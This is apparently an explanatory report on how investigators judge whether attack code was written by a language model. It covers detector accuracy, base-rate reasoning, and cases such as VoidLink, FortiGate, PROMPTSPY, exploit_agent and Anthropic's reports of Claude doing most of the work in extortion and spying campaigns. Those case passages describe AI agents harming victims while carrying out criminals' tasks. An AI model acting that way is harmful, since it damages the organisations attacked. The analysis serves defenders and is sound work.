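GTIG's analysts recognized an LLM's style by reading the script, and Google doesn't seem to have published how often such judgments are right. Other researchers have built software that classifies code as human-written or machine-written, and have reported its errors.

Their work grew out of code stylometry, which tries to identify who wrote a program from its layout, word choice and syntax. Layout includes indentation and blank lines, and word choice includes the names a programmer invents. To measure syntax, researchers turn the program into a tree that shows which parts contain others, then count its branches and levels. Reformatting a file changes its layout but not its tree.

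In 2015, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used such measurements to identify who had written C and C++ programs from a Google coding contest. They picked the right programmer from 1,600 candidates 92% of the time, as Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues recount in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025). By 2021, another team had done equally well with 8,903 programmers. However, deliberate edits to the code misled both systems in 99% of attempts.

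Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had an easier task than GTIG in one respect, because they had samples from every candidate programmer and their software only had to choose among them. Someone trying to tell whether an LLM wrote a script has no such list. A human author could be a student, a security researcher, a criminal or anyone else who programs, and no collection of samples represents them all.

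### How researchers train and test a detector

Researchers call software that separates human from machine code a detector. Most of them build one in roughly this way:

1. Collect code that people wrote. Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025), in *CoDet-M4*, used solutions from programming-challenge sites, plus code from GitHub, much of it from a collection that came out in 2019, before AI coding tools were common.
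2. Have LLMs write code for the same tasks. The LLM gets the original problem or a description of the human code, so the two halves of the data cover the same subjects.
3. Clean the data. Orel and colleagues removed duplicates, along with every comment and docstring.
4. Divide it. Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, kept 80% for training, 10% for choosing the best version of each detector and 10% for the final test.
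5. Train the detector on labeled examples. A simple one works from a few measurements, such as the average length of a function and the number of blank lines. A more powerful one starts as a language model that has already learned from a lot of code, and training adjusts it until its answers match the labels.
6. Run the detector on the test code and compare its verdicts with the truth.

The usual measure of success is the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the detector's "AI" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of AI code that it catches:

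```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Most researchers calculate F1 once for AI code and once for human code, then average the two. This stops a detector from scoring well by calling everything AI. If half the test code came from LLMs, such a detector would score 67 out of 100 for AI code and 0 for human code. Its average would be 33, compared with about 50 for random guessing.

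A good detector is close to perfect on code like its training data. The best one in CoDet-M4 scored 98.65 on Python, Java and C++ code from five LLMs and many human authors. The code it was given had no comments or docstrings, so an LLM's style must also show in the code itself, and detectors apparently don't need the explanatory text that catches a human reader's eye. Similarly, when Suh and colleagues removed comment lines, their best detector lost 3.8 points, a drop small enough to be chance, though they seem to have left Python docstrings in place.

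Tools made to detect machine-written prose don't work well on code. Suh and colleagues tested five of them, including the commercial detector GPTZero, and their average accuracy was between 48% and 51%, about the same as random guessing. Asking an older version of ChatGPT who wrote the code didn't work either, because it answered "human" about 99% of the time whether or not that was true.

### Why the scores fall on unfamiliar code

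The 98.65 score comes from a test on new code with the same sources, languages and LLMs as the training code. An investigator can't assume that match, so several teams also tested their detectors on code that differed from the training code.

Suh and colleagues trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on another. *CoDet-M4* tested its detector on new programming languages and then on short snippets from new sources. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) collected over a million samples from 43 models in seven languages. It trained one version of its detector only on solutions to programming puzzles and then tested it on general-purpose software.

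The broadest comparison comes from SemEval, a recurring competition in language technology. ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13* invited teams to detect machine-written code. The training data was 500,000 samples of puzzle-type code, more than nine-tenths of it in Python. The test data added five more languages and code from research and working software. Papers describing entries include *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026), *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) and *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026).

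The table gives each team's F1 on code like the training data and on unfamiliar code. The teams calculated F1 in slightly different ways, so the drop within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

| Work | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 82.6 | 43.2 | Dataset, often language too |
| Orel and colleagues, CoDet-M4 | 98.7 | 89.0 | Language |
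| Orel and colleagues, CoDet-M4 | 98.7 | 55.0 | Source and length of the code |
| Orel and colleagues, Droid | 98.3 | 49.6 | Purpose of the code |
| Chauhan and Nur | 99.3 | 84.5 | Language and purpose |
| *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* | 99.6 | 78.9 | Language and purpose |
| G and colleagues | 99.4 | 35.3 | Language and purpose |

A score in the seventies was good even in the contest, where everybody knew that the test would be different. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) describes an entry that scored 73.7 and came sixth of 81 teams. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) reports that the organizers' basic detector scored 30.5, well below random guessing.

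Detectors that do worse than guessing make a systematic mistake, usually labelling too much code as AI-written. The detector that G and colleagues built caught 88% of the AI code in the test, but nearly four out of five of the samples it labelled as AI were written by humans. It may have learned what human solutions to coding puzzles look like and treated everything else as machine-written.

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of language and purpose, using two million samples from 77 models in nine languages. The detectors were again trained on puzzle solutions in Python, Java and C++. Their average F1 was 63 when both language and purpose matched the training data, 42 when only the language was new, 20 when only the purpose was new, and 21 when both were new. A detector that works well on Python puzzle solutions can therefore fail on Python written for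 another purpose.

None of these experiments used exploits or other malicious code. An exploit would therefore be an unfamiliar kind of code for every detector in the table, and a verdict from one of them on the May script would be very weak evidence. GTIG doesn't mention using a detector, and its analysts had advantages over one. They could see that a docstring explained a secret flaw with no apparent reader in mind, and they have presumably read a lot of criminal code. The experiments don't measure how well such analysts do, but they show how easily a rule that works on one kind of code fails on another.

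Whether a long program points to an LLM depends on what people write for the same task. Ispas and Nisioi report that in the contest's training data, most of it Python, AI code was longer than human code, with a median of 726 characters against 319. In the C++ and Java parts, however, the human code was longer on average, as were the human Python functions in the comparison described earlier.

Comments can also mislead. Chauhan and Nur report that their detector misclassified a short GPT-4 function with a comment on almost every step as a human-written tutorial. It also misclassified a terse two-line function written by a person as AI-generated. GTIG, by contrast, treated tutorial-style text as a sign of an LLM, an inference that requires knowing how criminals write as well as how LLMs write.

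Detectors also tend to mistake human code for AI code more often than the reverse. In AICD Bench's human-or-machine task, Orel and colleagues found human samples that every detector labelled as AI, but no AI samples that every detector labelled as human. They saw no boilerplate, wordy comments or odd names in the human samples that would explain the mistake. The samples were unlike the human code in the training data.

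### New models and mixed authorship

The criminals' model is unknown and may well be newer than any model in these studies, so it matters whether detectors recognize code from LLMs they weren't trained on. The evidence is fairly encouraging. The best CoDet-M4 detector caught 87% of 126 programs from seven other LLMs, although it caught only about two-thirds of those from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. This result fits the finding, described earlier, that code from different LLMs is more alike than any of it is like human code. However, the test contained no human code, so it didn't measure false alarms.

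Code written partly by a human and partly by an LLM is harder to detect. When an LLM had filled gaps in human code or rewritten it, the same detector caught only about 65% of the samples, and it did worse the more human code remained. Orel and colleagues then trained it on mixed code as a third category, and it reached an F1 of 86 across all three. Skurla and colleagues came fifth of 32 in the part of the contest that included mixed code. On similar data, their detector did worst on mixed code, which it confused mostly with pure AI code.

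AICD Bench found the opposite error. The best detector it tested labeled 58% of mixed samples as entirely AI-written and recognized only 39% as mixed. Most of the mistakes involved programs from Fujii and colleagues' project, in which an LLM had rewritten human code to make it tidier. So a detector can miss the human's part in a program that an LLM has cleaned up, as well as AI's part in a mostly human program. If a criminal wrote the May exploit by hand and had a chatbot tidy it, a detector might wrongly label it entirely AI-written.

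Human editing also makes detection harder, because every change replaces some of the LLM's style with the editor's. The effect depends on how much of the code people changed, which an analyst who has only the finished file can't know.

### Telling which model wrote a program

Google said that the criminals' model was most likely neither Gemini nor Claude Mythos. Could style have told it that?

Bisztray and colleagues studied a version of this problem, identifying which LLM wrote a program. They wrote 300 templates for programming tasks, such as sorting a list of a given size, and varied the details to make 4,000 tasks. Eight LLMs each wrote a C program for every task, 32,000 programs in all. A detector trained on 80% of the programs was 97.56% accurate at telling GPT-4.1 from its close relative GPT-4o, and 95.40% accurate at choosing among five LLMs from different companies.

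But every program came from an LLM on the list, and the tasks in the test were probably close variants of tasks in the training data. Results are much worse with more candidates and more varied code. Ispas and Nisioi scored 42.2 at identifying whether code came from a human or one of ten model families, which still placed them seventh of 34. The best detector in AICD Bench scored 32.8 on a similar task. It recognized 81% of the code from OpenAI's models but only 18% of the code from Gemini, much of which it attributed to Gemma, another Google family. The detectors' average score fell from 15 to 5 when the code came from new models in familiar families.

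Style alone would therefore be a poor reason to rule out a model. Google may have had a better reason, at least for Gemini, because it runs the service and can check its own records.

### From a sign to a probability

If an analyst finds in a script a stylistic sign that is much more common in AI code than in human code, the probability that an LLM wrote the script depends on two numbers. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the sign appears in AI-written code than in human-written code. The base rate is the share of comparable code that is AI-written, whether or not it contains the sign.

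In this example with invented numbers, a sign appears in 60% of AI scripts and 5% of human ones, so its likelihood ratio is 60 / 5 = 12. The table shows the results when an analyst checks 1,000 scripts for it.

| Base rate | AI scripts with the sign | Human scripts with the sign | Chance that a script with the sign is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 60 / 105 = 57% |
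| 50% | 300 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 300 / 325 = 92% |
| 90% | 540 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 540 / 545 = 99% |

The same calculation is shorter with odds. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 12 gives odds of 12 to 9, which is a probability of 57%.

The sign is equally strong evidence in every row, but because the base rates differ, it leaves the answer nearly open in the first row and settles it in the last. The odds that the code is AI-written are 12 to 1 only when the base rate is 50%, though many people assume that "12 times more common in AI code" always means this.

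The likelihood ratio also depends on which human authors AI is compared with. If the script's author might be a security researcher who publishes exploits, and 30% of such researchers' scripts have the sign, the ratio falls to 2. With a base rate of 10%, the chance that AI wrote the script is then only 18%.

On the contest's test data, Chauhan and Nur's detector labelled 93.8% of the AI-written code as AI, but also 24% of the human code, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If 10% of the code being checked were AI-written, an "AI" verdict from this detector, which has an F1 of 84.5, would be right only 30% of the time. Chauhan and Nur say a person should review the code before anyone acts on such a verdict.

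Daniotti and colleagues estimated a base rate of about 30% for Python functions by American programmers on GitHub in December 2024. At that rate, code with the invented sign would have an 84% probability of being machine-written.

Their figure also came from a detector, which they ran on more than 80 million contributions to open-source projects. A detector that is too unreliable to judge one script can still be good enough to estimate the share of AI-written code in a large collection, because researchers can correct for its errors if they know how common they are. For example, if a detector flags 80% of AI functions and 5% of human ones, and it flags 27.5% of a collection, then about 30% of the collection is AI-written, even though nobody can say which of the flagged functions are false alarms. This correction depends on the error rates being the same for the new code, which the experiments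 above give some reason to doubt.

AI coding tools improved a great deal in the almost year and a half between the date of that estimate and GTIG's report, so the share had probably risen. But American open-source programmers aren't the right comparison for criminals with a secret exploit. Criminals may use LLMs less, because the large providers try to stop them, or more, because no employer has to approve the tool. A base rate anywhere from 30% to 80% seems defensible for the May script. With a likelihood ratio of 12, that range gives probabilities from 84% to 98%.

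### Why three signs are not three times the evidence

GTIG listed several signs, but their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the signs occur independently of each other in both AI-written and human code. In that case, three signs with a ratio of 12 each would have a combined ratio of 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728, and with a base rate of 10%, the chance that AI was used would be 99.5%.

The multiplication is right only if the signs are independent, meaning that within each group of scripts, human or AI, having one sign doesn't change the chance of having the others. Docstrings, help menus and tidy formatting aren't independent, because one careful habit tends to produce all three.

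In this invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 scripts are AI-written, and the rates for each sign are still 60% and 5%. The signs also overlap. Among human scripts with docstrings, 80% also have a help menu, and 90% of those are tidy as well. Among AI scripts with docstrings, the two figures are 90% and 95%.

| | AI scripts | Human scripts | Chance of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scripts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
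| With docstrings | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| And a help menu | 540 | 360 | 60% |
| And tidy formatting | 513 | 324 | 61% |

The second and third signs together add four percentage points. Nearly two in five scripts with all three signs would have a human author, but an analyst who multiplied would be almost certain that such a script was machine-written.

A sign with a different cause, such as the invented severity score, adds much more. If a script has both the score and the docstrings, multiplying their ratios introduces little error. But nobody seems to have measured how often either sign appears in criminal scripts, so the ratios would be guesses.

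### Easier to believe, and less informative

The sign is least useful in the last row of the base-rate table, although the answer there is the most certain. If LLMs write 90% of such scripts, an analyst who guesses AI without opening the file would be right 90% of the time. Finding the sign raises that to 99%.

The conclusion that AI was involved also becomes less informative as LLM use spreads. When hardly any criminals used LLMs, finding that one had would have set the attack apart and perhaps helped explain how it was possible. Once most programmers use LLMs for most things, the same finding applies to nearly every new script, including routine ones. A defender can't tell from it whether the attackers were unusually capable or could have managed without help, because "AI involvement" covers both writing a help menu and doing a skilled person's work.

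A high base rate of LLM-assisted code in 2026 makes it easier to accept that an LLM helped write the script, even though the published evidence is thin. It also makes that part of GTIG's finding less remarkable.

### How long the signs will last

A stylistic sign loses value if LLMs stop producing it or if people start to. Both seem likely.

LLMs change with every new version, and their developers have no reason to preserve a habit just because analysts find it useful. Many programmers also give an LLM standing instructions about style, which remove some of its habits as a side effect. Suppose the invented sign drops from 60% of AI scripts to 20%, while staying at 5% of human ones. Its presence would still be evidence of AI authorship, with a likelihood ratio of 4, but its absence would be almost no evidence of human authorship. With a base rate of 50%, a script without the sign would have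 a 46% chance of being AI-written, up from 30% before the change.

Human code is becoming harder to define as well. Programmers who read AI code all day may well pick up its habits, and many use it without saying so. Some of the "human" code the Droid researchers used dated from after AI assistants became popular, so they removed the 7% of human samples that their detector was least sure about. This improved the detector's scores slightly, but it may also have removed human code that looked machine-written. Code from before 2020 avoids the problem, but it is increasingly out of date as a sample of how people program.

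Publicity may also make these signs less reliable. Ryan Hurst, who has worked in computer security since the 1990s, responded to GTIG's report with *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* (2026). He points out that other attackers in the report had padded their malware with harmless LLM-written code to hide what it did. He thinks the signs that used to give AI away are becoming camouflage, and that any rule based on them will start to miss AI-written attacks.

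Hurst's conclusion seems right, but his example doesn't support it well. The padding makes the malware look more like AI's work, so a rule that searches for AI style would find plenty of it. The greater risk there is a false positive, where an LLM wrote only the padding but an analyst concludes that it wrote the working code too. False negatives are more likely to come from criminals who know what analysts look for. Sysdig described those signs publicly in February, and GTIG has since done the same.

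Statistics on AI-written attacks will also become distorted, because analysts can only count the attacks they recognize, and those will increasingly be the work of careless criminals. If fewer attacks contain tutorial-style comments in 2027, it is more likely that criminals or their LLMs have stopped writing such comments than that criminals are using LLMs less.

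## How analysts identified AI use in other attacks

Security companies had been calling attackers' code AI-written for about two years before GTIG did so in May 2026. In the early cases, their evidence was little more than the style of the code, which is also most of the evidence GTIG has published. In some later cases, they had direct evidence, such as an attacker's planning files or an AI company's records.

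### Style alone

Proofpoint's *Security Brief* describes a spring 2024 email campaign by TA547, a criminal group that breaks into organizations and sells the access. The group posed as the German retailer Metro and sent fake invoices to dozens of organizations in Germany. Opening the attachment led to a script that loaded Rhadamanthys, a data-stealing program. The script was written in PowerShell, a language for administering Windows. Each part had a grammatically correct and very specific comment above it, which Proofpoint's researchers had rarely seen from criminals or ordinary programmers.

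The researchers suspected that an LLM generated the script. They did not determine whether TA547 had an LLM write it, had one rewrite it, or copied it from someone else who had used one. They wrote that LLM use is difficult to confirm and that it made no difference to whether their products caught the attack.

Five months later, HP's researchers drew a much firmer conclusion from similar evidence. HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2024) describes a French email attachment from June 2024 that posed as an invoice and asked for a password. The attackers had encrypted the contents correctly, and HP didn't have the email that gave the password, so the researchers tried possible passwords until one worked. The attachment contained a chain of scripts that installed AsyncRAT, a free program for controlling someone else's computer. The first two scripts were easy to read and had comments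 explaining what each line did, even in simple functions. Because attackers normally want their code to be hard to understand, HP thought it "highly likely" that these attackers had used generative AI.

The encryption weakens that argument a little. Nobody could read the comments without the password, so the attackers may have seen no need to remove them. That still leaves open who wrote them, and a beginner who has learned from tutorials may also comment every line. HP's (2024) press release lists "native language function names and variables" as another sign but doesn't explain why. A French-speaking programmer might well choose French names without help from AI.

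Proofpoint "suspected" AI use and HP considered it "highly likely", although both relied mainly on unusually thorough code comments. A company's wording seems to depend on its habits as well as its evidence.

Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) gives a longer list of signs. On 18 August 2025, Microsoft detected a phishing campaign that used a small business's hijacked email account to try to trick people into giving up their passwords. The attachment looked like a PDF but was an SVG file, an image format that can contain a program. The attackers had encoded part of the program as a long series of business words, such as "revenue" and "shares", which the file decoded when someone opened it. The file also contained an invisible bar chart, so that anyone skimming the code would take it for a business dashboard.

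Microsoft's analysts suspected that AI had helped create such an odd disguise, so they asked Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security work. Copilot listed five signs that an LLM had been used, but each has other possible explanations.

| Copilot's indicator | Detail | Explanation without an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Long, descriptive names with random endings | `processBusinessMetricsf43e08` | A tool added the endings to stop names from clashing |
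| Over-engineered structure | Similar blocks of code for each decoding step | The programmer wanted to reuse the parts |
| Wordy, generic comments | "Advanced business intelligence data processor" | The comments were part of the disguise |
| Thorough but formulaic hiding of the code | Several conversions, one after another | An automatic tool for disguising code did it |
| Technically correct wrapping that the attack didn't need | An XML declaration, and a CDATA section around the program | A drawing program or a copied example supplied it |

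The comments are much weaker evidence of AI use here than in the other cases. Unlike the docstrings GTIG described, these comments about business intelligence help the attack, because the file is disguised as a business dashboard.

Copilot rated the code as highly likely to be synthetic, and Microsoft concluded that the campaign "likely used AI-generated code". Microsoft doesn't report how often Copilot is right about whether code is synthetic, or how it classifies code known to be human-written. In the detector experiments described earlier, an older version of ChatGPT was useless at this task. Copilot may be much better, but its five reasons are an LLM's explanation of its own answer, and without a known error rate they don't add much to the analysts' original hunch.

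Amazon's analysts were more definite. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group who broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices protect the edge of a company's network. The attacker exploited weak passwords rather than software flaws, then mapped each network with a custom tool written in Go and Python.

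The analysts saw "clear indicators" of AI-assisted development in the tool's code. Comments only repeated function names. The author had put more effort into formatting than into making the tool work well, and had left documentation sections empty. The tool extracted data by searching for bits of text instead of parsing the format properly. It worked, but failed on unusual input.

These signs don't fit well with those from the other cases. Amazon's analysts counted simplistic design, crude shortcuts and empty documentation as signs of AI, while Copilot counted over-engineered code and GTIG pointed to textbook formatting and abundant explanation. Each company could be right about its own case, because LLMs and the requests people make of them vary. But if both elaborate and crude code count as signs of AI, an analyst who suspects AI can find support in almost any script. Likelihood ratios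 could show which signs deserve weight, but none of the four companies gives them.

### Comments that reveal the request

Code comments can also reveal what someone asked an LLM to write. The May report from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) describes two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organizations. Both contain harmless filler code that disguises their purpose, and GTIG thinks an LLM generated it.

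Comments in CANFAIL describe particular blocks of code as unused. GTIG infers that the hackers asked an LLM for large amounts of inactive code and that the LLM wrote these comments to label it.

Comments that label filler code are better evidence of AI use than tutorial-style comments. Filler works only if an investigator mistakes it for real code, so a person who adds it by hand has a good reason not to label it. An LLM usually explains its output to whoever asked for it, and a hacker who copies the output without reading it closely will copy the explanations too. A person could have labeled the filler for a colleague and forgotten to delete the notes, but that seems less likely. The comments also suggest what the hacker asked the LLM to write, unlike the docstrings in the May exploit.

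The evidence of AI use is weaker for LONGSTREAM. It checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time, which is irrelevant to its purpose of downloading other malware. But hackers were padding malware with junk code long before LLMs, often with automatic tools, and a tool that picks from a short list of snippets would produce the same kind of repetition. GTIG does say that the inactive code is coherent and resembles ordinary administrative work, which many older tools could not produce. However, GTIG mentions no comments like those in CANFAIL, so the evidence for AI in LONGSTREAM is only stylistic.

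Even in CANFAIL, the comments are evidence only about the filler, not about the working part.

### Working files left in the open

In the FortiGate case, the attacker kept files on a server that anyone could open, so investigators could see how the attacker worked. AWS reports that the server held source code and AI-generated attack plans with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. The analysts concluded that the attacker used at least two commercial LLM services, one for most of the work and another for help moving around inside a network. In one instance, the attacker gave an LLM the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to get into more of its systems.

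The files also showed how much the attacker needed AI. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against systems that were up to date or well protected. Amazon's analysts judged that the attacker had low to medium skill, could not repair a failed exploit, and moved on to easier victims. Analysts can't judge skill this way from a script's style, because an LLM can give a skilled programmer and a novice the same script.

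The FortiGate case is also one of the few where a judgment based on style can be checked against other evidence about the same attacker, and the two agree. But it wasn't a fair test of how well the analysts could judge from style alone, because they had the attack plans as well as the code.

VoidLink, a set of tools for controlling hacked Linux computers, had more than 30 add-ons, could hide deep inside the operating system, and could explore cloud services. Researchers at the security company Check Point at first thought several people had built it over many months, according to the company's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026*. They then found internal files that the developer had left exposed, which pointed to one person working with an AI coding tool called TRAE.

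Security Affairs' *VoidLink shows how one developer used AI* reports that the files came from TRAE, which automatically saves key parts of the user's instructions in helper files. The developer had apparently copied them, along with the source code, to a publicly accessible folder on a server. One document, in Chinese, set out the project's basic requirements. Check Point could read the instructions that started the project, though it didn't have the full conversation between the developer and the model.

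The researchers then tried to rebuild VoidLink by giving the leaked plans to an AI model in TRAE, one stage at a time. The resulting code closely matched the original. This shows that a model could have built VoidLink from those plans. It is slightly less conclusive about whether one did, because any two programs built from the same detailed plans will have a lot in common. Together with the helper files, however, the match makes a purely human origin very hard to believe.

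Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) reports that Check Point saw VoidLink grow far faster than the schedule in the leaked plans. An investigator who had only the schedule would have concluded that the project took much longer than it did. Check Point could correct the error because it had been watching the malware change.

In *VoidLink* (2026), Check Point Research concludes that AI wrote the malware "almost entirely" and that a single person was "likely" in charge. According to Security Boulevard, nobody had used VoidLink in an attack by then, so the finding concerns only how the malware was built.

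Of these cases, VoidLink most clearly shows the risk of relying on style to identify AI use. The program was sophisticated and almost entirely machine-written, but the experts who examined it first thought a team of skilled people had made it. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, which puts VoidLink at 88,000 lines of code, says that AI's involvement is "often invisible in the finished artifact". If the developer hadn't made a mistake, analysts might still think people wrote VoidLink.

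In its September 2026 report, GTIG also described an exposed server running a system called Recon, which collected stolen passwords and access keys. Help Net Security reports that the server held files named AGENTS.md, KNOWLEDGE.md and agentic_vuln_research.md, plus a folder called "memory". Programmers use AGENTS.md files to give standing instructions to AI agents, so the names alone are good evidence that someone had set one up. Soon after GTIG detected the server, a working dashboard for more than 23,800 stolen secrets replaced the open folder. Investigators who found the server later might have seen the stolen data but not the files that showed how the attacker had collected it.

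### Programs that call a model

Some malware contacts an LLM while it is running, and then the evidence of AI use is in the program itself. The security company ESET found an example called PROMPTSPY, which Help Net Security's *PromptSpy* describes as the first known Android malware to use generative AI in this way. Screens and menus differ from phone to phone, so a malicious app can't know in advance where to tap. PROMPTSPY gets directions from Google's Gemini, in steps that GTIG worked out from its code:

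1. The app converts the buttons and text on the screen, with their positions, into a long piece of text.
2. It sends this to a model called gemini-2.5-flash-lite, together with a fixed prompt and a goal.
3. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and the coordinates for it.
4. The app performs the action as if a finger had touched the screen.

One goal was to pin the app in the phone's list of recent apps, which makes it harder to close.

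Analysts can tell that PROMPTSPY uses an LLM without judging the style of its code. The program contains the prompt, the name of the model and a module called "GeminiAutomationAgent", and anyone with a copy can check. GTIG had to work out whether an LLM helped write the zero-day exploit, and this evidence doesn't answer that question for PROMPTSPY. It also doesn't prove that the LLM matters much. Computer Weekly reports that ESET researcher Lukáš Štefanko said generative AI plays only a minor role in how PROMPTSPY runs, although he thought it could make the malware much more adaptable.

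A system on an attacker's server can contain the same kind of evidence. GTIG found exploit_agent, the AI system in its November report, on another exposed server. The system turned software updates into exploits and ran them with no person involved. It was connected to several LLMs, some from leading AI companies and some running locally. Help Net Security reports that a comment in Russian in a settings file described the access keys for the LLMs as "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)".

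Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, quotes a comment in the same file with the instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". This sounds like an AI assistant warning its user against pasting secrets into a conversation. If so, an LLM probably helped set up the system as well as run it, and the comment reveals a request to the LLM, much as the comments in CANFAIL do.

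This is strong evidence that somebody built a system in which LLMs write exploits, but weaker evidence of what the system achieved. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't name the operator or say how many victims there were. Google also didn't establish that an exploit from the system had led to the stolen data on the server. The data could have come from ordinary hacking scripts on the same server, including some for guessing passwords. The word "pilot" suggests an early trial. Google's short announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, refers more broadly to "bad actors" who use "autonomous LLM frameworks", although the published evidence comes from one server.

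AI attack tools can leave traces on the victim's side too. GTIG says the ready-made tools now popular with hackers leave "recognizable identifiers" and "code-level traces", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. GTIG expects attackers to become stealthier.

Analysts can be certain that a program uses AI without knowing who made it or why. In August 2025, ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, meaning malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write scripts that searched for files, copied them and encrypted them. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and said it looked like a prototype or unfinished work.

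PromptLock turned out to be the work of New York University researchers, who had built it to study whether an LLM could run a ransomware attack and had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET was right about the AI and right that the program looked unfinished. But the code didn't show that academics had written it, and many news stories had already treated it as a criminal's invention. The same mistake is less likely with the May exploit, since Google says it came from a group with a record of attacks. Google must have identified the group from evidence other than the signs of AI, because docstrings and prompts look the same whoever is using the LLM.

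### An AI company's own logs

The company that runs a model can see the most, because its logs may contain both the attacker's prompts and the model's responses. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its AI coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Claude helped break into networks, choose which data to take, decide how much money to demand and write the ransom notes.

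In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. The attackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check them.

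A finished script doesn't show how much of an attack AI carried out. To estimate that, an investigator needs a record of the whole process, including the failed attempts. A provider's logs can be its strongest evidence, but outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's estimate because the company didn't publish its logs. Some security researchers complained that it also left out technical details that would have let them look for the same attackers elsewhere.

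Google has similar records for Gemini. In the May report, GTIG quotes a prompt in which a hacking group called UNC2814 told the model to act as a router security expert and then asked for help finding flaws. GTIG also reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test sample exploits. In both cases GTIG could describe what the hackers had asked for, so it didn't need to infer AI use from coding style.

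GTIG wrote, however, that it did not believe anyone had used Gemini for the criminals' exploit. If that is correct, Google's logs can't contain the conversation that produced the script. The company whose model was used might have it, but no AI company seems to have said publicly that it does.

Even when logs exist, they have gaps. A provider sees only what happens on its own service, and Amazon's attacker used at least two services. Models that run on the attacker's own computer, as some of exploit_agent's did, leave no record with any provider. An account name can also mislead, because criminals steal access to LLMs and resell it. The logs would then contain the attacker's prompts under the victim's name. Help Net Security reports that some victims of such theft faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

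AI providers can embed some evidence of AI use in image files. In 2026, a suspected North Korean group used fake recruiter profiles to trick employees of cryptocurrency companies, and the profile photos carried SynthID, an invisible watermark for AI-generated content. GTIG treated the watermark as confirmation that AI had made the photos. GTIG mentions no such watermark in the May script.

### Where the May exploit fits

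Google's published evidence on the May exploit is near the weak end of this range. The docstrings, help menus and formatting are the same kind of evidence that Proofpoint and HP cited. The invented severity score is stronger evidence, like the fake repository in Sysdig's cloud case. Google has disclosed no planning files, prompts or logs. Its unpublished indicators may include some, which would move the exploit further down the table.

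| Evidence | Cases | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | TA547, AsyncRAT scripts, Microsoft's phishing file, LONGSTREAM, **the May exploit** | An LLM may have written or edited the code | Whether it did more than tidy up |
| Invented details | Sysdig's cloud case, **the May exploit** | An LLM was probably involved, if the detail proves false | How much the LLM did |
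| Comments that reveal a request | CANFAIL | What somebody asked an LLM to write | Who or what wrote the rest |
| Exposed working files | FortiGate attacks, VoidLink, Recon, exploit_agent | How the attacker used AI, and for which tasks | Whether everything went as planned |
| Calls to a model | PROMPTSPY, PromptLock, exploit_agent | The program uses an LLM when it runs | Who wrote the program, and why |
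| A provider's logs | Anthropic's two cases, UNC2814, APT45 | What the attacker asked and what the model answered | Work done by hand or with other models |

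## Whether AI found the flaw or only wrote the exploit

An LLM's part in the May exploit could have been anything from a minute of tidying to nearly the whole job. Defenders most need to know whether it found the flaw. If criminals still need a person for that, they can use only as many secret flaws as their people can find or buy, but if an LLM can do it, they can look for more by paying for more computing.

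### Four degrees of involvement

AI could have been involved to any of four degrees:

1. **Tidying.** A person found the flaw and wrote a working exploit, and an LLM then cleaned up the file.
2. **Writing.** A person found the flaw and described it to an LLM, which wrote the exploit.
3. **Helping with the search.** A person looked for flaws with an LLM's help, for example by asking it to explain the tool's login code, and then spotted the flaw.
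4. **Finding.** An LLM read the code and pointed out the flaw, perhaps with no more direction than a request to look for one.

Help Net Security describes a spying group linked to China that had Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex write its exploit scripts but used Burp Suite, a conventional testing tool, to look for flaws in web applications. An investigator who saw only the scripts could have wrongly credited the LLMs with finding the flaws as well.

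The table shows which degrees each published sign could support.

| Sign | Tidying | Writing | Helping with the search | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstrings, help menus, formatting, color class | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Invented severity score | Yes, if the LLM added documentation | Yes | No | No |
| Type of flaw | No | No | Weakly | Weakly |

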